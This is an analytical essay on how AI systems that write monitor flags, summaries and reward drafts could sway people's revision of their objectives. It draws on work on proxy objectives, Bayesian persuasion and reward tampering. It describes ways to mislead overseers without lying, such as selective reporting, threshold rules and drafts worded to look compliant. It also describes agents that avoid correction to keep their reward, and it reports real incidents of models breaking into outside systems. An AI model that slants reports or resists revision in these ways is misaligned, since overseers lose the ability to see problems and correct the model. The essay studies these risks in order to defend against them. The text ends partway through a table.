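# How Optimized AI Systems Can Influence the Revision of Their Own Objectives

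## How people revise an AI system's objective, and where the system can affect the revision

Developers build many AI systems by choosing a measurable goal and adjusting the system until it scores well on that goal. The goal rarely covers everything they care about, so they watch how the system behaves and change the goal when they dislike what they see. Such a change is an objective revision. To make one, people need information, such as logs, complaints, warnings and summaries, and eventually a draft of the new goal. AI models now produce a good deal of this material. A system optimized for its present goal may therefore be able to shape the evidence people use to decide whether to change that goal.

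### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is the measurable goal that designers give a system in place of everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

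All four goods compete for the same limited attention and screen space, so the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. An even split gives each good a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets diversity and well-being fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, total value rises, levels off and then falls, ending below its starting point whichever two goods the designers measure. One remedy they propose is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals, though this works only under certain conditions.

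*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why designers don't write a complete objective at the start by comparing the task to drafting a contract. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, extra engineering costs money, and nobody yet knows how to turn some values into a score. Sometimes designers leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. In the best-known example of an incomplete objective, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a cluster of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which makes revision a normal part of running an AI system.

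### How training works

Optimization means adjusting a system's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time to improve a score. In a modern recommender, a training program makes these adjustments rather than a person.

In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, so a designer who wants to change the proxy objective usually edits that function.

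For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for scoring the system's outputs. Developers instead ask people to rate or compare a sample of outputs, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the main system on those predictions, so it learns to produce what the raters would probably approve of, including what they would approve of by mistake.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models as judges. The judge reads an output and written instructions, then returns a score or a verdict. In the April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it extensively used other Claude models as graders, monitors and scorers during training and testing.

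### One revision cycle

Suppose a video site rewards its recommender for minutes watched. A small team runs the recommender, and every Monday a language model sends the team a report on the recommender's performance.

The recommender picks videos for several million people. Over a month, it starts offering many more health-scare videos to anyone who has watched one, because those viewers keep watching. Evidence of this appears in the viewing logs, in complaints, and in a survey that asks people whether they regret the time they spent. A monitor (an AI overseer that checks another AI system's behaviour and reports on it) reviews this evidence and flags whatever looks wrong. Each week, a language model condenses the flags and that week's figures into a two-page report. The head of the team reads the report and decides that the recommender should get less reward for showing health-scare videos.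 An AI coding assistant drafts a new reward function with a penalty for minutes that viewers regret, the head of the team approves it, and the engineers retrain the recommender.

The revision channel is everything through which the team learns how the recommender is doing and changes its objective. An overseer is any person or AI system whose judgement affects whether and how the objective changes, so the monitor and the head of the team are both overseers. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has the same structure but fewer steps: monitor, decide and intervene. Its interventions include retraining a model, redesigning the alerts and suspending use.

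YouTube has automated more of the cycle than this imaginary site. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a set of agents built from Google's Gemini language models that can run programs and work through many steps. One agent queries the user logs, forms hypotheses (for instance, that videos which people share also hold them longer) and writes new reward functions. Another ranks these functions, tests the best ones on live users and collects the results. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the collected metrics at the end. One reward function from this process multiplied the old formula by a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. It raised the main metric for the part of YouTube where it was used by 0.17%.

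Wang and colleagues report no slanted output from these agents. The agents are also not the same model as the recommender whose reward they rewrite, which matters for whether any part of the system would benefit from a slant. Still, the case shows how much of a revision channel can run through AI, and YouTube is not the only example. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses language models as recommendation engineers in a closed loop. In tests reported in *AutoRSE* (2026), agents with one graphics processor and 12 hours per task could already improve strong recommenders unaided, mostly through engineering refinements and seldom through new ideas.

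AI developers revise their models in a similar way. During early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. It responded by adding training environments that provoke and penalize specific behaviours, including acquiring extra access privileges and destructive clean-up.

### Flags, summaries and drafts

AI assistance enters the video site's revision cycle through the monitor's flags, the language model's summaries and the coding assistant's drafts. Slanted output causes different harm at each of these points.

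If the monitor passes over the health-scare videos, the complaints never reach the two pages and the team never sees the problem. Something similar happened at Anthropic, for innocent reasons. The company monitors its staff's use of Claude, and a second stage discards 95% of what one of the monitors flags. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing cluster. The monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic attributes this to the second stage's emphasis on more serious kinds of risk.

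A slanted summary leads the team to misjudge a problem it sees. The complaints appear in the Monday report, but they are described as seasonal variation or left to the last paragraph, after a long account of record viewing figures. The head of the team could check the logs, but people often stay close to the first assessment they see. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants in one experiment anchored on an algorithm's score, which did not make their decisions more accurate, and a 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. These experiments concern scores and diagnoses. Whoever writes a two-page report has more room to influence the reader, because they also choose what to include.

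Even when everyone agrees on what is wrong, the assistant may word the change in a way that doesn't fix it. Suppose the team wants to penalize minutes that viewers regret. The assistant's draft instead penalizes minutes spent on videos that moderators have labelled harmful, and moderators have labelled very few of the health-scare videos. The attached note reads "reduces reward for harmful health content", which is true. The head of the team approves the draft, and the recommender can keep recommending much the same videos as before.

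A reviewer who reads the note first is less likely to catch this. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, identify the same weakness in the review of AI-written code. The agent submits an explanation with its code, so the reviewer tends to confirm the stated intent rather than evaluate the code independently. They argue that this can affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. Their analysis rests on public documents about how AI companies arrange their oversight, and they have not confirmed that the effect occurs in practice or measured its size. But submitting an explanation with a change is common. YouTube's agents, for example, submit each proposed change as an "explanation" and a "delta", which is the edit itself.

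### Why people accept the help

AI systems can produce more transcripts than people can read. In 2026, after learning that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. An automated first pass narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, which would still take that person about 77 years, and Claude reviewed those. In Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use, researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week as of April 2026.

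The researchers get to those 50 partly through summaries of summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing the interactions that a person should open. Sumers and colleagues write that having people read unflagged traffic would be impractical at this scale and might intrude on users' privacy. When staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. That is a good result for an older model summarizing ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how accurate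 summaries are when the model writing them has something to gain.

A team that revised its objectives without agents would also do so less often, and perhaps less well. Wang and colleagues estimate that YouTube's manual process runs one to ten experiments a week, each taking an engineer an hour or more, while the agents run about a hundred, with no engineering time per experiment. On the site-wide metric, the agents' changes beat, on average, 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by hand in the previous six months.

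### Incentive, learned behaviour and intention

Discussions of this problem often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a system would gain from influencing the revision of its objective, that training has taught it to do so, and that it intends to do so.

A system has an incentive to influence a revision if one outcome of the revision scores higher than another under its current objective and the system can affect which one happens. The recommender meets the first condition. A penalty on regretted minutes will reduce the minutes watched, so under the current objective a week in which nobody notices the health-scare videos scores higher than a week in which somebody does. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what it can affect. A recommender that only ranks videos cannot change the Monday report, although it might still change its viewers' tastes, which researchers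 call user tampering. If the same model also writes the report, it can influence the revision directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described this possibility in 2018, writing that a robot that predicts a rewrite of its reward may withhold information to preserve the reward it has. They had more advanced systems in mind than those of the time.

A system may have an incentive to influence the revision of its objective but never learn to act on it, because training strengthens behaviour that has actually led to reward. If the recommender's reward stops at the end of each viewing session, it is never rewarded for what happens to the report on Monday, and it may never learn to influence it. A system can also affect the revision without having an incentive to do so. Suppose the site trains its report writer on readers' ratings, and readers rate cheerful reports slightly higher. The writer will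 gradually produce more cheerful reports and place complaints lower on the page, which will make the revision weaker, even though the writer's reward never depended on the revision.

Intention is the most demanding of the three claims because it requires that the system represents the coming revision and acts in order to change it. Outsiders struggle to establish intention even with a complete record. When Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins, it reported that the models appeared to believe they were inside a simulation, because they had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

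The later sections test the claims about incentive and learned behaviour, and mostly leave intention aside because a revision can go wrong without it. In the most serious of the break-ins, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other safeguards would have caught it, including monitors that block actions as they happen. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to conceal anything or evade oversight. A team relying only on the reasoning monitors would have received no flag and had no reason to revise anything.

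## Theory: revision works only if overseers see the true state

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, a system that keeps optimizing a fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off. They also prove that the system can make people steadily better off if people change the objective at regular intervals. In the second proof, people observe the actual state of the world before each change. The team at the video site reads a two-page report instead, and the guarantee can fail if that report misleads them.

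### Why a fixed proxy fails

The model describes the world as L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute people value. Utility, U(s), measures how good a state is for them and rises with every attribute. A cost function, C(s), also rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C(s) is zero or less. In the recommender example, L is 4, U is the sum of the four attributes, and C is the sum of their squares minus 100. The designers give the system a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, two in this example. The system then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the limit on C(s) allows.

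Suppose the system settles in a state where an attribute missing from the proxy, such as community well-being, is still above its minimum. The system could lower well-being slightly and use the freed attention and screen space to raise revenue. The proxy score would go up, so the system had not finished optimizing. Therefore, wherever the system settles, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum. This doesn't require deception, as *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) also stresses. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about effort: an optimized AI agent under-invests in any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover.

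An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an attribute outside the proxy can fall low enough and if utility and cost satisfy a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) raises two objections. First, attributes may not be able to fall that far, and in one of Neth's examples a system that maximizes one of two goods still raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. Second, compactness excludes every utility function with a floor, although a bad proxy can do harm even when utility has one.

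Neth's own condition is easier to apply. It concerns an attribute that the proxy leaves out and that is above its minimum today. If every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The people who run a video site could reasonably believe that their users' well-being meets this condition.

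A proxy that rewards everything people value can still fail if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, a restaurant system is trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals, because a score that rises with both can be highest at that extreme. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not establish how often training would produce one. A revision may therefore have to correct the weights in an objective as well as what it covers.

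These results all concern a fixed objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives were benign, and that people could typically fix the problem by changing the objective.

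### Why regular revision can help

To choose a better proxy, people need to know where extra resources would add the most utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the sensitivity of an attribute and define it as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained by raising the attribute slightly divided by the resources this uses. In the recommender example, raising any attribute by one unit adds 1 to utility and uses about 2s of the limit, where s is the attribute's current level. The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is higher for scarcer attributes. It is 0.25 for an attribute at 2 and about 0.07 for one at 7.

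The rule is to put the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy. The system still takes resources from the attributes outside the proxy, but these are now the ones where resources do the least good, so every small transfer raises utility. The rule works only near the starting point, because sensitivities change as the system acts. As well-being rises, for example, further increases use up more of the limit, so its sensitivity falls. A system that kept maximizing only well-being and diversity would eventually drive revenue and engagement quality to their minimum, repeating the original problem with different attributes.

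So people return after a fixed interval, look at the new state, recalculate the sensitivities and replace the proxy. Each round is guaranteed to raise utility until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, when no set of J attributes is clearly the right choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a stronger version in which the system leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. This version reaches the best possible state if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes.

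### What the guarantee assumes

The system must not waste resources. Without this assumption, it could destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the safest policy would then be to switch it off immediately. The system must also move slowly enough to stay, between revisions, within the region where raising the current proxy still raises well-being, so a faster system needs more frequent revisions.

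Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy. They assume this in their model. At each interval people send a new proxy or an instruction to stop, and the system obeys, even if it would score higher on its current proxy without the change.

The model also assumes that at each revision people see the value of every attribute over the whole period so far. Neth finds this hard to reconcile with the reason for using a proxy, which is that some attributes are difficult or impossible to measure. To work out sensitivities, people also need to know how much each attribute contributes to utility, and Neth questions why people who knew all this would use a proxy.

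A partial answer is that a team may be able to judge something once a month that it cannot score for every recommendation. For example, a survey of a few thousand users can show that well-being has fallen, even though nobody can compute the effect of one video on one viewer. But the guarantee then depends on the survey and on whoever summarizes it.

Neth also considers a less demanding rule, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether utility is rising or falling, not the value of each attribute. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, and a misleading report can make it fail too.

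### A false report reverses the revision

The following example uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with invented numbers. Utility is again the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 98.25. The team can put two attributes into the proxy. A false report understates revenue and overstates well-being.

| Attribute | True value | True sensitivity | Reported value | Sensitivity implied by the report |
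|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Engagement quality | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Diversity | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| Well-being | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.08 |

A team that saw the true state would add well-being and diversity to the proxy. The system could then give up 0.01 of revenue and use the freed resources to increase well-being by about 0.035. Utility would rise by about 0.025, or 2.5 for each unit of revenue given up.

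A team that relies on the report chooses revenue and diversity instead. The system can now reduce well-being, already the scarcest attribute, by 0.01 and use the freed resources to add less than 0.003 to revenue. Utility falls by about 0.7 for each unit of well-being lost. The team followed the rule correctly, and the system neither wasted resources nor resisted the change. If the system fully optimizes this proxy and the minimum for each attribute is zero, total utility drops from 18.5 to about 14.

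The reported values look possible because their squares add up to 97.25, which is within the limit. Their total is 19.5, which is higher than the true total of 18.5 but still below the maximum of about 19.8. If the total had been 19 at the previous revision, a team using Neth's rule would see an improvement and carry on, although utility had fallen.

An independent revenue figure would expose this report. With revenue at 7 and the other three values as reported, the squares add up to 130.25, well over the limit. But a different false report could match the revenue figure, such as one that lists revenue as 7, engagement quality and diversity as 3 each, and well-being as 5.5. This report satisfies the limit and leads the team to choose engagement quality and diversity. Moving resources from well-being to engagement quality then loses about 0.6 for each unit of well-being. Checking what is easy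 to measure rules out some false reports, but well-being can still drop out of the proxy.

### A report can mislead without lying

A report can change a decision without containing any false numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies a sender who decides in advance how to investigate a question and a receiver who learns the result. The receiver knows how the sender designed the investigation and interprets the result correctly. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome honestly. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the result makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who designs the investigation to make conviction as likely as possible can get one 60% of the time.

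The same calculation applies to an overseer deciding whether to keep an objective. Suppose that 30 of every 100 objectives are adequate, and that the overseer keeps one only if it is at least 50% likely to be adequate. If the monitor disclosed everything, the overseer would keep 30. Now suppose instead that the monitor reports "adequate" for all 30 adequate objectives and for 30 of the 70 inadequate ones, and that the overseer knows this rule. An objective reported as adequate is then exactly 50% likely to be adequate, so the overseer keeps all 60.

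The overseer gains nothing from these reports. Without them, the overseer would do best to revise all 100 objectives, which is the correct decision in 70 cases. With the reports, the overseer correctly revises 40 and correctly keeps 30, for the same total of 70 correct decisions.

A monitor can follow such a rule without making a false statement. For example, it might flag an objective only when complaints pass a threshold, set high enough that it flags no adequate objectives and misses 3/7 of the inadequate ones. Its reports that complaints stayed below the threshold are always true. A summary can work the same way through a fixed choice of what to measure and which facts to include. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the sender withhold some or all of the results doesn't change the possible outcomes, as long as whatever the sender reports is verifiable.

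Nobody needs to design the rule. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) interprets ordinary training on human ratings as producing one, because ratings rise when users believe the model has followed their instructions. On this reading, the model's statements about its own work become signals that training shapes to produce that belief. This interpretation doesn't establish how often any given monitor passes a faulty objective.

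Overseers usually have more than one thing to decide, so Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the analysis to a list of yes-or-no questions. A human wants to answer as many as possible correctly, while an AI system that knows the answers has the objective of getting the human to say yes as often as possible. If the questions are independent, the system's best reporting rule leaves the human no better off than with no report, just as in the example with one objective. If the answers are correlated, the human can gain something, because a report that changes the human's belief about one answer also changes their beliefs about others. Even then, the reports close at most half of the gap between the human's unaided score and a perfect score.

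### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender's rule stays fixed. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make the same assumption about AI models, on the grounds that developers fix a model's weights when they deploy it. This is reasonable for a single version of a monitor, but it is less reasonable to assume that the overseer knows the rule. The team would have to test the monitor on cases where the team already knew the answer to discover that it passes 3/7 of inadequate objectives. An overseer who mistook the reports for full disclosure would keep every objective reported as adequate, so a monitor that always reported "adequate" would have all 100 objectives kept.

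If the overseer understands how the reports arise, 60% is the maximum. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can do no better under any other form of communication, even one that allows lying. The sender can do worse if the overseer doubts that the stated rule is in force. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a political leader sometimes chooses what a central bank's report says, and the firm that reads it cannot tell when. In the example of the 100 objectives, suppose something replaces the monitor's report with "adequate" at random. If this happens more than 3/7 of the time, "adequate" does not convince the overseer even when the monitor is otherwise honest, and the overseer revises everything.

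An overseer can also demand more certainty. If it keeps only objectives that are at least 90% likely to be adequate, the sender's best rule passes only one in 21 of the inadequate objectives. The overseer then keeps about 33 of the 100 objectives and decides correctly in about 97 cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver could obtain full disclosure if it could commit to taking the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remained. At the video site, the team would then have to revise the objective whenever the evidence was less than conclusive. Evidence about well-being is rarely conclusive, so the team would also revise many objectives that were working.

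### What a second source changes

The overseer in the 60% example is exactly on the borderline after reading "adequate", so even a little independent information is useful. Suppose the team also runs a spot check that catches 20% of inadequate objectives and never raises a false alarm. The check catches 6 of the 30 inadequate objectives that the monitor passed, so the overseer keeps 54 objectives instead of 60 and decides correctly in 76 cases instead of 70.

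This gain disappears if the monitor's rule adapts to the check, as it might if training continues while the check is in use. The monitor can then pass 37.5 inadequate objectives per hundred instead of 30. The check catches 7.5 of them and 30 remain, so the overseer again keeps 60 objectives and makes 70 correct decisions. By the same arithmetic, a check of this kind must catch more than 4/7 (about 57%) of inadequate objectives to help against a fully adapted rule.

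A second reporter with the opposite interest can do more than a spot check. Suppose one monitor benefits if the team keeps an objective and another benefits if the team revises it. After an "adequate" report that leaves the overseer at 50%, the other monitor gains by revealing anything that might tip the decision towards revision. In this simple case, if each monitor can disclose whatever it likes, at least one has a reason to disclose more until everything is disclosed. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows more generally that competition tends to increase the information revealed when senders can choose any signal, including one correlated with other senders' signals.

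Real monitors may not have that freedom. One might see only the viewing logs and another only the complaints. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each sender can use. Experiments with people fit the theory fairly well. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) finds that a single sender used noisy signals and that receivers followed the resulting suggestions, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two competing senders revealed more in total, but still much less than everything.

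Collina and colleagues show that competing AI systems can sometimes serve a user as well as a perfectly aligned one, even if every one of them is biased. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours good treatment but also the drugs of one manufacturer. If every relevant manufacturer has a model, averaging the models' interests cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's own aim. The result requires that some weighted combination of the systems' interests come close to the user's. Two monitors that both benefit whenever the team keeps an objective cannot meet this condition, because averaging two biases in the same direction does not remove them.

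## Theory: when an optimized system gains by influencing its revision

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system accepts every new proxy. Whether it would score higher by interfering with a revision depends on how its actions affect its reward and which version of the objective it uses to judge the future. Several designs remove the incentive to interfere in simple models, but they rely on assumptions that often fail when the system writes reports for the people who revise it.

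### Finding an incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision and its consequences. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for other events. Solid arrows run from causes to possible effects, and dotted arrows show what information the system has when it decides.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to look for instrumental goals. An event is an instrumental goal if the system can cause it and it raises the system's reward. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the system's decisions, through the event, to a reward, though such a path does not guarantee that the event is an instrumental goal.

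Under an older definition, a system had an incentive to control an event if it would score higher by setting the event at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this overstates incentives, because it counts events that the system cannot bring about. For example, a recommender would gain from an extra public holiday but cannot declare one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates the opposite case, in which the system has no incentive to control an event because the event does not influence the reward.

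If one model at the video site both ranks the videos and writes the Monday report, its report can influence the team's decision, which can change next month's reward function and therefore the model's later reward. If a separate model writes the report and its only reward is the rating readers give the report that morning, the team's decision does not affect that reward.

The answer is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply exactly the same statistics, but in each pair only the diagram with the true causal structure gets the incentives right. If the site keeps or replaces its report writer according to how the recommender performs, the team's decision affects the writer's future after all, and a diagram without an arrow for that effect will miss it.

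### Rocks, diamonds and an editable objective

Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. A system can do this by changing the reward function or the information that reaches it. In feedback tampering, the system changes the reward function by influencing the human feedback used to train or update that function. The boat that circled its targets was not tampering, because it exploited a poor reward function without altering it.

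Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, but they started the agent with the wrong settings, d = −1 and r = +1. If the agent crosses the square where a user stands, the user corrects the settings to d = +1 and r = −1. Two other squares each hold one setting, and stepping on either square switches its setting between −1 and +1.

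A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the total reward it will receive, as measured by whatever reward function is in force at the time. Its best plan is to switch d to +1, avoid the user and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 at each step, compared with 2 for the rocks alone under the original settings and 1 for the diamond alone after the user's correction. The agent therefore replaces its objective with one that is easier to satisfy, rather than protecting the original objective.

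Alternatively, the agent can judge the future by its current reward function, an approach Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At step k, this agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₖ holds the reward function's settings at step k. The standard agent instead maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where the settings can change over time. A current-objective agent has no reason to make its future reward function more generous, because it doesn't use that function to score its plans.

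The agent may still have a reason to prevent a change. Suppose it considers that a correction would alter its later behaviour. If it crosses the user's square, it will later remove the rocks and fetch the diamond, which scores −1 under its current settings instead of +2. This revision-aware agent therefore avoids both the user and the settings, and gathers rocks.

A revision-blind agent also uses its current settings, but it plans as if it would go on using them for every later action. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid the user's square. It walks straight past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as the designers intended. But it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage, so Everitt and colleagues regard the choice between these two designs as a trade-off.

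If each of the three agents wrote the Monday report, the standard agent would gain from a report that leads the team to adopt an easier objective. The revision-aware agent would gain from one that persuades the team to keep minutes watched as the objective. The revision-blind agent would neither gain nor lose from the team's choice, if the assumptions discussed below hold.

Whether a real system resembles a revision-aware or a revision-blind agent may depend on details that engineers choose for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning method that accounts for the actions the agent will actually choose, may naturally produce revision-aware agents. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may naturally produce revision-blind ones.

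Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the revision-aware case to almost any goal. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in people overruling it, then, other things being equal, it can expect to achieve more of its goal when it is less likely to be overruled. This gives the agent an incentive only if it has a way to lower that chance that would help its goal more than hinder it.

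Clark also argues that a goal of promoting everyone's welfare would not remove the incentive, because only a few people can overrule the agent and harm to them barely affects the population's total welfare. If ten people oversee a system that serves ten million, the overseers make up one millionth of those whose welfare counts. This calculation assumes that total welfare is the sum of individual welfare and that misleading the overseers harms nobody else. The incentive reverses if the agent is uncertain what its goal should be and expects people's interventions to be informative.

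### Learning what people intended

This kind of uncertain agent tries to maximize the intended reward function, Θ*, which is fixed but which the agent cannot observe. It uses people's corrections, ratings and instructions as evidence to estimate Θ*. Everitt and colleagues call this design direct learning.

Feedback then affects the agent's reward only by changing the agent's later actions. When an event can affect the reward only through those actions, the agent can gain from influencing the event only by making it more informative. A direct-learning agent in the grid goes to the user as soon as possible if it considers the user trustworthy, and it ignores a source it considers unreliable.

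The weakness is how the agent decides what is reliable. The agent never observes Θ*, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to Θ*, and designers have to specify that relationship. A common choice is to assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of the task, but this doesn't describe feedback from people the agent has misled. If the specification is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as noise. An incentive to obtain information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

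The counterfactual design doesn't require designers to specify how feedback relates to the intended objective. Instead, they choose a safe policy that has little effect on people's judgement, and the agent optimizes the reward function that people would have set if it had followed that policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by tampering with the actual settings, because they don't determine the objective it optimizes.

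At the video site, a safe policy would be hard to choose. If it were last year's ranking method, the health-scare videos would not have spread, viewers would not have complained, and the team would not have added a penalty. The agent could then disregard the penalty the team actually adopts. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a counterfactual agent may ignore an update that people would not have made under the safe policy. A better choice would keep the actual rankings and change only the report, for example by sending the team a fixed set of figures and a random sample of complaints. The agent would then need to predict what the team would have decided after reading that material.

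### The assumptions, tested on a report writer

Everitt and colleagues state their assumptions as missing arrows. One assumption for the current-objective agents is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This holds in the grid, where changing d doesn't move any rocks. It can fail in a company, where people read the reward function. Once the team has approved a penalty for regretted minutes, it may consider the problem solved and stop running the survey. Creators may change their videos when the company announces the penalty, before the recommender changes any rankings. When the reward function has such effects, even a revision-blind agent may gain from influencing the revision.

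Another assumption is that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. A revision violates this assumption because it shows what the overseers have noticed. If complaints on the first page of a report lead to a new objective and complaints on the second page do not, the writer learns how its readers respond. A revision-aware agent might provoke a change to observe the reaction. The revision-blind agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never see later reward functions.

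Finally, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. Suppose the site trains its coding assistant on whether engineers accept the reward functions it drafts. The assistant's reward then depends directly on the revision. Judging the future by its current objective doesn't help, because that objective is to have drafts accepted. A team can do more to satisfy this assumption than the other two, by not scoring its monitors, summarizers and drafting tools on what the revisers decide.

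Direct learning needs similar assumptions about people's feedback. The feedback must not change the world by itself, tell the agent anything except what people intend, or count as reward. Developers break the last condition when they reward a model for high ratings, because the ratings are then both evidence of what people want and what the model maximizes.

A report can also affect the current reward. If the site scores its system partly on how many unresolved problems the Monday report lists, the system can raise its score by listing fewer. This form of tampering changes the information that reaches the reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its field of view. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

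One remedy is to base the agent's reward on its internal estimate of the world instead of its observations. A predictive model needs an accurate estimate to anticipate what it will observe later, so the estimate can stay accurate even when the observations are false. For a model that writes reports on viewers' well-being, the reward would depend on the model's internal representation of their well-being, whatever the report says. This works only if the reward function can interpret that representation correctly.

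### Rigging and influencing a learning process

A revision channel is also a process by which a system learns its objective while acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes such a process as a rule that takes the full history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function. The process is riggable if the expected reward function depends on what the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

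The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever objective that parent names. The banker objective is worth 10 and the doctor objective is worth 1, because the banker objective is easier to satisfy. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

| What the child believes | Expected value of asking the mother | Expected value of asking the father | Learning process |
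|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
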